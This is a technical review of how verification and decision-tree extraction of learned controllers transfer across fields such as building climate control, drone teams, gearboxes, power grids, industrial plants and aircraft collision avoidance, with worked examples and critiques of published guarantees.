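The inference assumes that the method succeeded because of the mathematical form. COOL-MC's own results contradict this. In one benchmark, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid. The tool verified a policy on an 11 × 11 grid, but the model checker failed on a 12 × 12 grid, although the task, the form and the specification were the same. The number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, because the agent and the two obstacles have two coordinates each, so it rose from about 1.8 million to 3 million.

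A better argument for transfer would name the features of field A that each step of the method relied on, then establish whether field B has them too.

### Properties that favour transfer

Seven properties matter most, and each supports particular steps of the pipeline.

1. The state consists of a few named quantities that sensors can measure. Without this, extraction produces a tree that is very large, unreadable or impossible to run. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees that tested raw observations matched the network in 78.2% of states, compared with 97.9% for trees that could test quantities such as the distance to the nearest target. Poor measurement also weakens verification, because a wrong reading puts the system in the wrong leaf box. Bridge inspectors can differ by several grades on the same component, and Gross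 had to assume that the grades were correct.

2. The oracle can give an action for any state. DAGGER and VIPER rely on this whenever the copy reaches a state that the oracle would have avoided. If the field has a finite environment model, a model checker can serve as the oracle. For the sepsis benchmark, Gross used one to find the best action in every state and then trained a network to imitate it. An oracle of this kind works only on the model's numbered states and has no action for anything outside them.

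3. The environment model has a known error. Closed-loop verification without a model is impossible, and with an unreliable model it gives an exact answer to the wrong question. A known error can enter the proof as a safety margin. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for insulin dosing that uses a learned model to predict the patient's glucose after each candidate dose. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as a failure, but the shield penalizes any dose for which the prediction falls below a stricter limit. If the predictions were never more than 15 mg/dL too high, a limit of 85 would be strict enough.

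4. Engineers can write the specification before failures occur. Otherwise they verify the wrong thing. The bridge policy had to keep all three bridges from failing for 20 years, and failures after that did not count. Gross tested whether the policy exploited this by feeding it a false date, so that it always acted as if the last four years had begun. The probability of a failure rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance towards the end. A specification that stops at year 20 permits exactly that.

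5. There is a safe default action. Repair and deployment both need one, because engineers must put something in place of a leaf that fails its check, or of a controller that meets an unforeseen state. When the output of Sarkar's controller contradicts the glucose readings, the pump returns to a preset background rate and alerts a person. The bridge simulator also has a fallback, which is the first affordable action on its list. That action is to do nothing to any bridge. It is always available, but it is not safe for a bridge in poor condition.

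6. The field tolerates a grid. Rounding continuous quantities for probabilistic model checking must not change the outcome much. Gross tested one side of this by merging the ten condition grades of one bridge into three before passing them to the policy. The probability of failure hardly changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. The model itself kept all ten grades, so the test shows that the policy tolerates rounding and not that a coarser model would be accurate. Insulin dosing is harder to put on a grid. With 20 levels per reading, an hour of glucose readings alone has 20¹² possible combinations, about four quadrillion, although a patient could produce only a small fraction of them.

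7. Conditions stay stable over time. Without stability, a proof can expire after deployment even though the policy has not changed. The platelet model uses demand figures from one regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and Gross warns that the verified policy may not suit other hospitals or regions. The same applies to that blood bank if its demand changes. Running the proof again is a practical answer if it is quick, as with the bridge policy, for which the main check took 51 seconds.

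### Five fields compared

The scores below are judgements, not measurements. Process control here means controlling chemical plants and similar installations. Its scores vary from plant to plant.

| Property | Building control | Process control | Collision avoidance | Sepsis treatment | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, measured state variables | Good: six readings, though heat in the walls is hidden | Partial: sensors track temperature and flow, but composition often arrives late | Good: seven named quantities | Poor: 47 features describe a largely hidden condition | Partial: one main reading, which lags behind the blood |
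| Oracle for any state | Good: a planner can act on any reading | Good: many plants already use planning controllers | Good: the lookup table covers the whole grid | Poor: records contain only what doctors did | Partial: a trained policy always gives a dose, but it learned from simulated patients |
| Model with known error | Partial: the physics is known, but each building differs | Partial: the physics is known, but equipment wears | Good: geometry and speed govern most of an encounter | Poor: the probabilities come from past records | Partial: simulators exist, but patients differ widely |
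| Specification in advance | Good: comfort limits | Good: pressure and temperature limits | Good: minimum separation | Poor: death is clear, but a wrong dose is not | Good: a target glucose range |
| Safe default action | Good: hand over to the conventional controller | Partial: shutdown is costly and can bring its own hazards | Poor: staying on course can be fatal | Poor: withholding treatment can be fatal | Partial: a background rate, unless glucose is already too low |
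| Tolerance of a grid | Good: temperatures change slowly and setpoints are whole degrees | Partial: slow processes tolerate it, fast reactions may not | Partial: the table is a grid, but some advisories apply only in narrow areas | Partial: grouping patients loses detail | Poor: the necessary history multiplies the states |
| Stable conditions | Partial: occupancy and equipment change | Partial: raw materials and equipment change | Good: the physics is fixed and procedures change slowly | Poor: medical practice changes | Partial: a patient's response varies with illness and exercise |

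Adding up the scores in a column would be misleading because each gap affects different steps. Sepsis treatment lacks a reliable model, so a closed-loop proof is weak evidence about real patients, but engineers can still check a rule on single decisions, such as a maximum dose. Collision avoidance has no action that is safe in every state, but its lookup table provides a fallback action wherever a compact policy fails a check. In insulin dosing, the hidden state is the main obstacle because it affects extraction, the environment model and the size of the grid.

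### What changed when tools moved

COOL-MC has the clearest record of use across several fields. It verifies the trained network directly, without extracting a tree, so its record is evidence only about transferring verification. Three studies from 2026 used the same training algorithm (PPO), procedure for building the chain of states that the policy can reach, and model checker (Storm).

| | Sepsis treatment | Platelet ordering | Bridge maintenance |
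|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 25 dose combinations | 31 order sizes | 64 combinations of repairs |
| States in the full model | 717 | 1,684,220 | 156,579 |
| States the policy can reach | 717 | 5,209 | 27,856 |
| Bad outcome | Death | Running out of platelets within 200 steps | Failure of a bridge within 20 years |
| Probability under the policy | 12.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Lowest possible probability | 12.5% | About 3 in 10 billion | 0% |
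| Origin of the probabilities | Patient records | Demand at one blood bank | Mostly artificial |

Most of the work that could not be reused went into the environment models. For platelets, Gross rewrote a published ordering model in PRISM, the modelling language that Storm reads. The new version splits each day into two steps, an order and then the day's demand, so the 200 steps in the table cover 100 days. It also adds a variable for orders in transit and caps daily demand, and the cap slightly distorts the probability of very high demand. For bridges, Gross added a repair budget that all three bridges share and replaced the earlier model's cost function with a reward for survival. Each study also needed new labels for bad states, and the platelet study used a smaller network than the other two.

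These cases show that the procedure can transfer between fields, but they are limited evidence of how easily it does. Dennis Gross carried out all three, and every model was small enough for Storm to find the best possible policy without learning. COOL-MC also requires a fixed list of actions and a policy that depends only on the current state. Gross notes that continuous drug doses would need rounding, and that a policy using the patient's history would need a larger state.

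Storm also supports dtControl, a tool that turns computed controllers into decision trees. The earlier version worked on a finished controller without using the probabilities behind it. To guarantee that a smaller tree stays within a tolerance, Kinská and colleagues connected the tool to Storm. They also had to extend Storm's programming interface so that it could check controllers that choose at random or leave several actions open. To apply the tool to a new problem, a user now needs only a specification and a model in one of two standard languages. The tool can also export a tree for use with other versions of the same model, but this reuses the policy without its guarantee.

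VIPER's weak point for transfer is verification. Its extraction algorithm stayed the same across tasks, but the verification method changed with what was known about each system. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the equations of motion are available, because they are for most real robots, including walking ones. The assumption fits robotics and aviation, but nobody has comparable equations for a patient with sepsis.

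The same method can need different settings even on two textbook problems. König and colleagues ran the same cycle of verification and retraining on cart-pole and continuous Mountain Car. Boxes represented the reachable states well in cart-pole. For Mountain Car, the researchers used zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with slanted sides that can track how position and velocity depend on each other. They also divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and verified each one separately. When a proof failed, they traced the failure back ten steps in cart-pole but had to go back all 200 in Mountain Car, because a car's failure to reach the hilltop shows only at the end of the run, while the mistake may have happened at any step.

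### From one controller to a team of drones

The most ambitious of these transfers extends tree extraction and probabilistic model checking from single controllers to teams that communicate. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, three, five or seven simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to reach three fixed targets together within 200 steps. Each drone can stay still or move in one of four directions. It detects targets up to two cells away and can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells.

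The extraction algorithm, CART, needed no change, but its inputs did. The study defined 50 quantities that a tree could test. Adding positions and distances to the raw observations raised fidelity from 78.2% to 89.4%. Adding received messages then raised it to 94.7%, and task information raised it to 97.9%. Someone has to design such quantities again for each new field.

A program then translated the trees into PRISM, using only whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent because squared distances on the grid are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25. Because the trees copy the network imperfectly, the model takes each leaf's action with a probability equal to the share of test states in that leaf for which the network chose the same action (94% on average), and otherwise picks another action at random.

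A model of the whole team would have too many states, so the study verified collisions pair by pair. The probability that any two drones collide is at most the sum of the probabilities for all pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

Five drones form ten pairs and seven form 21. This inequality always holds, but the probability for a pair also depends on the other drones nearby. The study replaced those drones with a statistical model, built from 1,000 further simulated runs, that sorts their behaviour into 48 kinds of situation. The pair probabilities used in the inequality are therefore estimates.

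| Drones | Fidelity | States | Time for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 97.9% | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 96.8% | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

For five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 specifications, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The two specifications they missed were about teamwork. The drones had a 43.8% probability of reaching all three targets, below the required 50%, and they divided up their roles less often than required.

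The safety margin is less certain than these figures suggest. The study calculates a 0.41% probability of a collision among seven drones, with a possible error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total. The probability could therefore be as high as about 2.1%, although the study describes this total as well below the 1% limit. The true risk is probably low, since simulation gave 0.38%, but the proof does not establish this.

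The study also shows how much the method depends on tolerance of a grid. It repeated the procedure with two other kinds of team, whose drones exchange lists of continuous numbers instead of one of 128 codes. These teams did their task about as well as those using codes, but after the study grouped their messages into 128 clusters, the trees matched the networks in only about 85% of states, and verification took around three times as long. Trees that tested the continuous messages directly matched the networks about as often, but could not be translated into a finite model.

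Moving from the grid to realistic flight would require rounding positions and speeds to cells. According to the study, this would probably multiply the number of states by 10 to 100. For seven drones, that would mean roughly 100 million to one billion states.

A change in starting positions is easier to handle. The results assume that the drones start at random places, but users can substitute another distribution and verify the same trees again. The measured fidelity would no longer apply, however. Most of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred in crowded areas, so the trees may match the networks much less closely if the drones start close together.

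## Buildings, engines and industrial processes

Building control has most of the properties that favour transfer, so it is a fairly easy test of the methods. An and colleagues took their office controller through every step from training to a checked decision tree.

### A random planner turned into a tree

The oracle is a planner that uses a neural network, trained on the building's records, to predict the next room temperature from the current one, the five disturbances and the setpoints. At each step the planner draws 1,000 random sequences of setpoints for the next 20 quarter-hours, predicts the outcome of each and applies the first setpoint of the best sequence. Because the draws are random, identical weather led to 15 °C in some runs and 22 °C in others.

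An and colleagues run the planner many times for each state and keep the setpoint it chooses most often. This gives one fixed answer per state, but that answer can misrepresent a wide spread of choices. If the planner chooses 15 °C in 28% of runs and 20, 21 and 22 °C in 24% each, the label is 15 °C, which amounts to "off", although 72% of runs gave a much higher setpoint. The median would be 20 °C.

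Labelling also takes a lot of computing time. A grid with 20 values for each of the five continuous inputs has 3.2 million states, and at half a second per planner run it would take 444 hours to visit each state once. An and colleagues therefore sample states from the building's records and add a little noise. They chose the noise level so that the noisy Pittsburgh data stayed closer to the original data than data from New York, which has the same climate class, did.

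CART then fits a tree of unlimited depth to the labelled states. Control performance stopped improving after about 100 labelled states, which take 28 minutes to produce, but the trees kept growing as more states were added. A tree fitted to 100 states has at most 100 leaves, so trees much smaller than the final ones would probably have controlled the building just as well.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
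|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected under the "too warm" rule | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected under the "too cold" rule | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

### Gaps in the leaf check

The zeros for the "too warm" rule may mean very little. The study's plots show the heating setpoint, which can be at most 23 °C, and the rule applies only above 23.5 °C. If An and colleagues checked this setpoint, no tree could have failed the rule.

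The printed algorithm also tests only leaves whose temperature range lies entirely outside the comfort range, so it skips leaves that straddle a limit. For any combination of weather and occupancy, some leaf must handle a room at the 20 °C limit, and that leaf covers temperatures on both sides unless the tree has a threshold at exactly 20 °C. A leaf with no temperature test on its path covers every temperature and is never checked. The claimed 100% guarantee therefore does not hold for the algorithm as printed. Testing every leaf whose range extends outside the comfort range would restore it.

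An and colleagues intend the comfort rules for occupied hours, but the algorithm checks only temperature, not occupancy. In an empty room the reward counts only energy, so the lowest setpoint is the best choice. Some of Tucson's 88 "failures" may have been sensible decisions for an empty building, and correcting those would waste energy.

The correction crudely resets a failed leaf to the middle of the comfort range, which is 21.75 °C in winter, although the system accepts only whole degrees. An and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores overshooting and ensures only that the temperature moves in the right direction.

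### One step is not twenty

An and colleagues check the rule about staying comfortable by sampling. They draw a comfortable state, apply the tree's setpoint and use the learned model to predict whether the room will still be comfortable 15 minutes later. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps, because a run that fails later must first reach a comfortable state whose next step fails, and the sampling covers that state too.

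This argument confuses the share of states that fail at the next step with the share of states from which a run eventually fails. Suppose 20 states form a line, each leading to the next, and only the last leads out of the comfort range. A one-step check finds one failure among 20 states and reports 95% safe, yet the room becomes uncomfortable within 20 steps from every one of them. In a different building, 5% of states might fail at once and the others never, and 95% would then be correct for any horizon. If each step carried an independent 5% risk, the probability of at least one failure in 20 steps would be

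1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The planner looks ahead twenty steps, or five hours. With a one-step success rate of 95%, the risk of at least one failure in that time could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It would be 64% if failures were independent, but it is probably lower, because a cold spell affects many steps in a row and so failures are likely to cluster.

Simulating whole runs would answer the question with modest computation. The steps within a run must be computed in order, but the network can process thousands of runs in parallel. The result would still depend on the learned model, which also produced the labels. If the model overestimates how fast the room warms, the planner chooses setpoints that are too low, and the check passes them because it relies on the same overestimate.

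This shortcut has mild consequences in an office, because a room at 19.9 °C already counts as a failure, but using it for a pressure limit would be dangerous.

### How much energy the tree saves

An and colleagues report that their tree saves 68.4% more energy than CLUE, an earlier method that also plans with a learned model. Both savings are measured against the building's default controller in a simulated January.

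| City | CLUE's saving (kWh) | Tree's saving (kWh) | Difference (kWh) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 129.6 | 149.6 | 20.0 | 15% |
| Tucson | 32.5 | 71.8 | 39.3 | 121% |

The 68.4% is roughly the average of the two relative gains. The Tucson gain is large mainly because CLUE saved so little there. Over the two cities combined, the tree saved 37% more than CLUE. The absolute gains were about 0.6 and 1.3 kWh a day for a five-zone building of 463 m². The test also covered only one winter month, so it provides no evidence about cooling, when the "too warm" rule would matter most.

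The tree chooses a setpoint in 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 326 milliseconds for CLUE. Since the controller acts every 15 minutes, the speed does not affect comfort, but it does let the tree run on a cheap device without a graphics processor.

### Other evidence from buildings

Several other studies have reduced learned building controllers to rules. Cho and Park (2021) extracted a decision tree with at most four tests per path from the last 50 of 500 training episodes, and compared it with the network over three August days. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, replaced a learned policy with a tree that behaves very similarly but needs over 70% fewer sensors. Using fewer sensors also reduces the chance that a faulty reading leads to the wrong leaf.

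*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) fitted small decision trees to agents that manage a building's battery. It reduced the actions to charge, idle and discharge, and limited each path through a tree to five tests. One rule, for example, discharges the battery when it is more than 90% full. The study concludes that the trees are useful as explanations but cannot replace the agents.

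Another approach leaves the network in place and certifies it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, and uses this bound to derive that temperatures stay within their limits, with a margin of about 2 °C. The certified policy reduced comfort violations by 67% compared with rule-based control. The study's 27.6% energy saving came from a second, uncertified agent, so neither policy achieved both results. All results are from simulation.

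A simulator need not be very accurate to train a controller. Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard of Columbia University trained agents on building models with deliberately wrong thermal properties, and the agents still controlled temperature effectively (*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?*, 2025). This makes extraction easier, because a controller trained on a rough model can be good enough to serve as the oracle. It does not make closed-loop verification easier, because the proof must account for every error in the model.

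A model built from operating records can get cause and effect backwards. The hotel system in *From Data to Valves* at first predicted the effect of a valve position from the seven most similar moments in the records. The existing controller opens the chilled-water valve when a room is hot, so for some rooms the model associated open valves with heat. A policy that closes the valve in an overheating room could pass verification against such a model. The developers dropped this model, and the second version learns every night from the building's recorded transitions.

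### Learned control on real equipment

The hotel system runs in shadow mode on 104 air-conditioning units, logging its recommendations while the existing control moves the valves. Its effect on comfort and energy in the real building is therefore still unknown. *From Data to Valves* lists earlier systems that did control equipment, including one for radiant heating and one for chillers with hard constraints. Mulayim and colleagues ran their learned controller in a house. None of these systems used an extracted tree.

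The hotels rely on fixed limits that no learned component can change. The valve command can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, and a further rule prevents rapid small adjustments. These limits hold for any network, but they slow the valve, which needs at least 50 minutes to open fully from closed.

These limits restrict the speed of the valve but not its direction, so a network that slowly closes the valve while the room overheats would satisfy them. An and colleagues check the rule that a room that is too warm must get cooling. Their check would catch this error, so a building could use both the limits and the rule.

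### From a network to a gear-shift table

Extraction suits car engineers because they already work with tables that they can read and adjust by hand. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (2025), Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues trained networks to choose the gear of an automatic transmission, then converted the networks into trees and the trees into tables. The state consists only of vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The reward penalizes fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed curve.

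Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn a table directly, but this needed more training data, because each entry has to be learned separately, and it required choosing the grid beforehand. With a network as the oracle, the tree-learning algorithm sets the thresholds. The small state also made sampling simple. They queried the network at 100 values of each quantity, a million states in all, including situations that never occurred in training.

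Every threshold in the tree becomes a grid line in the table, so for N₁, N₂ and N₃ thresholds on the three quantities the table has

(N₁ + 1) · (N₂ + 1) · (N₃ + 1) entries

A tree with three tests per path had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so its table has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The trees matched their networks consistently only at a depth of about nine tests. A tree of that depth can have 511 thresholds and at most 512 leaves. If the thresholds were spread evenly over the three quantities, its table would have about five million entries. Converting a tree to a table therefore makes sense only for shallow trees.

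| Policy | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with three tests per path | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing shift logic | 38.76 | 8 |

The test procedure allows up to ten faults, moments when the car strays too far from the prescribed speed. The tree kept about 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy. Laflamme and colleagues also picked it because it was the smallest tree that beat the existing logic on this driving cycle, the one used for training. On other cycles, trees this small generally performed worse and less consistently, while trees with six tests per path generalized about as well as the networks.

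The table's main advantage was that a fault was easy to see. With light pressure on the pedal, a speed above 39.54 km/h and more than 3,667 engine revolutions per minute, it selected fifth gear, while every neighbouring entry at that speed and pedal position selected eighth. The network and the existing logic both stayed in eighth gear in that situation. An engineer could change this entry and test the result. Laflamme and colleagues found the fault by inspection and did not prove any properties. However, a program could check a rule such as "never below sixth gear at this speed with light pedal pressure" by going through the 30 entries.

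The reward left out comfort and wear, and both the network and the tree shifted gears much more often than the existing logic. All the tests ran in simulation. In the last test, the table replaced the shift logic in the original control software, which looks up the gear every 2 milliseconds, whereas training used half-second steps. Laflamme and colleagues leave tests in real vehicles to future work.

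### Power grids, process plants and industrial computers

Power grids are a harder test because operators have many more actions and a mistake can spread. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a simulated grid with 14 substations and 219 possible switching actions that redirect power between lines. They trained a neural network and copied it into a decision tree with 100 leaves, using only states in which at least one line carried over 85% of its limit.

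The tree agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, yet it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was not fully trained and still chose actions partly at random, while the tree always chose the same action in a given state. Rerunning the network so that it always takes its preferred action would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not verify the tree, and describe it as a candidate that still needs independent safety checks.

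A leaf-box check would be of little use here, because whether a switching action overloads a line depends on the flows in the whole grid. Even a rule about the next step therefore needs a power-flow model. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead while the system runs, and replaces it with no action if a line would exceed 98% of its limit. Inaction is a doubtful fallback, however, since in Dmitruka and Freivalds's tests an agent that never acted kept the grid running for three weeks in only three of 100 episodes.

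Many chemical plants already follow a simple, readable policy, a hand-written recipe of operating steps with simple linear controllers. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) lets the learning algorithm adjust only the numbers in the recipe, which takes much less data than learning a whole policy. The result is readable without extraction. Engineers could also try to prove the recipe safe for the full range of permitted numbers, so that the proof covers whatever the algorithm chooses.

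Industrial plants mostly run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), computers that repeatedly read all their inputs, run a program once and write the outputs, a cycle called a scan. *Trace2ST* (2026) extracts programs from these machines rather than from neural networks. A language model writes a program in Structured Text, a standard PLC language, and a second program runs it on the recorded inputs and counts the scans in which every output matches the record.

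This score is a form of fidelity, so parts of the program that rarely run hardly affect it. *Trace2ST* therefore also uses recordings designed to trigger unusual behaviour. The same replay test would be useful for extracted trees, because a tree must be translated into a PLC program before a plant can use it, and a proof about the original tree does not cover translation mistakes.

### What industrial loops need

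Valves, pumps and motors take continuous commands, so a tree with one fixed output per leaf moves them in jumps. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) puts an equation in each leaf, and reports that the tree closely follows the planning controller of a chemical reactor. Equations are harder to verify than fixed outputs. Suppose a leaf covers room temperatures T between 23.5 and 26 °C and opens the cooling valve by 20 · (T − 23) percent. The opening ranges from 10% to 60%, so the leaf violates a 15% minimum near 23.5 °C. A linear formula always reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the box of inputs the leaf covers, so checking the corners is enough. A nonlinear formula needs a solver or guaranteed bounds on its output.

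Delays can break a policy that looks correct at every single step. Take a controller that removes half of the measured gap between a room and its target at each step. With current readings, a gap of 1 degree falls to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If the readings are three steps old, the next gap is

x(t + 1) = x(t) − 0.5 · x(t − 3)

If the room starts at a steady 1 degree from its target, it overshoots to 1.25 degrees on the other side, then swings back to 1.5 degrees on the first side, and the swings keep growing. Each action is right for its reading, so a check of individual steps passes. To model the delay properly, engineers have to include the three previous readings in the state, which increases it from one quantity to four and makes closed-loop verification harder.

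Interlocks are separate safety functions that override the controller, for example by closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. An environment model that omits them describes behaviour that the plant will never show. Interlocks also affect the plant's records, where an action may come from an interlock rather than the controller. To learn how the plant responds, engineers need the action that the equipment carried out, which *From Data to Valves* records regardless of its source. To copy a controller, they need the action that the controller chose, which the records may lack.

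Hardware is less of an obstacle for trees than for networks. Finding the right leaf takes a few comparisons, and the longest path sets an upper limit on computing time, which matters for a PLC with a 100-millisecond scan. The hotel network, by contrast, runs on a separate computer with a graphics processor in each building.

### Functional-safety rules for machine learning

Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown system. The basic international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by integrity level and requires stricter software development and checking methods at higher levels. An office thermostat that only affects comfort usually falls outside the standard, so a proof about its controller is good engineering but not required by law or contract. An interlock in a chemical plant falls under a related standard,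 IEC 61511, which IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) lists in a new collected edition.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). IEC says the changes include a clarification on artificial intelligence, and that the part on software clarifies the requirements for formal methods and gives separate guidance on data-driven systems. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

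The new edition sorts AI software into three classes. Broadly, class I is software that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III does not yet have adequate methods. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* includes class I directly and class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software.

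TS 22440 is unfinished. Its examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the series is complete, there is no full set of rules for class II software.

Extraction could avoid much of this difficulty. A 30-entry table is ordinary software that a reviewer can read in full, so engineers have a good argument for class I. The network would then count as a development tool, for which the new edition has its own requirements. IEC's 2025 draft definitions distinguish direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other tool, from indirect verification, which depends on another tool. Reading the gear table by hand would be direct, while a proof by a solver such as Z3 would be indirect and would depend on the solver being correct. Reading a tree with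 1,646 leaves by hand is hardly realistic.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), preceded TS 22440 and described three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and in the design of safety functions. Extraction belongs to the third use, and the hotel system is close to the second. The design in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) is also close to the second. It follows TR 5469 in placing two monitoring layers around a neural network that controls heavy machinery. The lower layer intervenes when a disturbance degrades performance past a set threshold, and the upper layer supervises the machine whichever controller is active.

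Laflamme and colleagues chose a table over a neural network because ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, makes no provision for machine learning, and they treat a network in the control software as prohibited. ISO (2024) has since published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. Engineers who want to use a network in a gearbox now have a document to follow, so the case for replacing it with a table depends more on whether they value being able to read and correct every entry.

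## Aviation

The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance are compressed copies of a lookup table, whereas the gearbox engineers started with a network and turned it into a table. The lookup table is therefore the oracle, and engineers can compare any replacement with it entry by entry.

### How designers compute the tables

The tables come from calculation, not from learning. The designers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process on a grid of states, with costs in place of rewards. A collision costs a great deal and an advisory to turn costs a little, so the system stays quiet when it safely can. Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the encounter, then gives every advisory in every state an expected cost:

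cost(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min_a′ cost(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost. The formula is the same as the Q-function's, except that the minimum makes the system choose the best advisory from the next step onwards.

Suppose an intruder will pass in two steps, and the sideways separation is 0, 1 or 2 units. If it is 0 when the intruder passes, the aircraft collide, with a penalty of 1,000. The advisory "clear of conflict" has no penalty, but with a probability of 10% the separation shrinks by one unit, unless it is already 0. A turn has a penalty of 10 and a 90% probability of adding one unit, up to the maximum of 2. Otherwise the separation stays the same.

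The calculation starts with the last step. At a separation of 1, "clear of conflict" has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and a turn costs 10. The lowest costs for the three separations are 110, 10 and 0. The calculation then moves back one step and uses these as the future costs. At a separation of 1, "clear of conflict" now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20, and a turn has an expected cost of 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.

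| Separation | Last step: clear | Last step: turn | Step before: clear | Step before: turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 110 | 110 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

At run time, the system looks up the row for the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

The real grid has 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 relative headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which makes 89.8 million states. The best advisory also depends on the previous one, since a pilot already turning left should not be told to turn right without good reason. Boniol and colleagues therefore use five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table takes 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB. The grid is already a compromise, because the unreduced output of the calculation takes hundreds of gigabytes, according to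 Christensen and colleagues.

The costs take up most of the memory. Each state takes about 10.5 bytes, enough for five costs of two bytes each. Storing only the best advisory would take three bits per state, or 168 MB for all five tables. That would fit into the 512 MB of a current flight management computer, although the computer has other work to do. But ACAS Xu needs the costs to handle several intruders at once, and some implementations use them to interpolate between grid points.

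The 45 networks of Julian and colleagues approximate the costs in only 2.4 MB, or about 53 KB each. They agree poorly with the tables in states that need a turn, which is why two groups published exact alternatives in 2026.

### The table as a diagram

Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of a network. This is a graph of yes-or-no tests that some verifiers use to store sets of states. They illustrate the idea with a function of three yes-or-no variables. Such a function could represent the rule that an aircraft should turn if an intruder is near and either ahead or closing in.

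A table for this rule has eight entries. A tree that always tests "closing in", then "near", then "ahead" has seven tests, some of them unnecessary. For example, if the intruder is closing in and near, it makes no difference whether it is ahead. Removing unnecessary tests and merging identical ones leaves a diagram with four tests. Testing "near" first reduces this to three, because no other test is needed when the intruder is not near. The order of the tests therefore affects the size of the diagram. For any fixed order, each function has exactly one smallest diagram, so two smallest diagrams with the same order are identical exactly when they represent the same function.

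To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues encode the grid values of each quantity in bits. Distance, bearing and heading take six bits each, and the two speeds and the time take four each, so 30 bits identify a state. The encoding also affects the size of the diagram. Suppose a quantity has four grid values, and a weak turn applies only at the middle two. In ordinary binary the values are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Neither bit alone separates 01 and 10 from the others, so the diagram needs three tests. Boniol and colleagues use Gray code, which numbers the values 00, 01, 11 and 10, so that neighbours always differ in one bit. The second bit is now 1 only for the middle two, so one test is enough. Gray code helps because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

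A program then builds one diagram for each advisory, containing exactly the states for which the table gives that advisory. Every state has one advisory, so a state that is in none of four diagrams must belong to the fifth, and the program can drop the largest. Reordering the tests also saves space. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, it reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The best order puts the time until loss of vertical separation near the end, which suggests that this time affects the advisory less than the other quantities. Boniol and colleagues conclude that splitting the networks by this time, as Julian and colleagues did, may not have been the best choice.

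The finished diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or 11.9 MB for all five. They are 340 to 520 times smaller than the original tables, but much of the reduction comes from leaving out the costs. They are 12 to 19 times smaller than a list of advisories stored at three bits per state.

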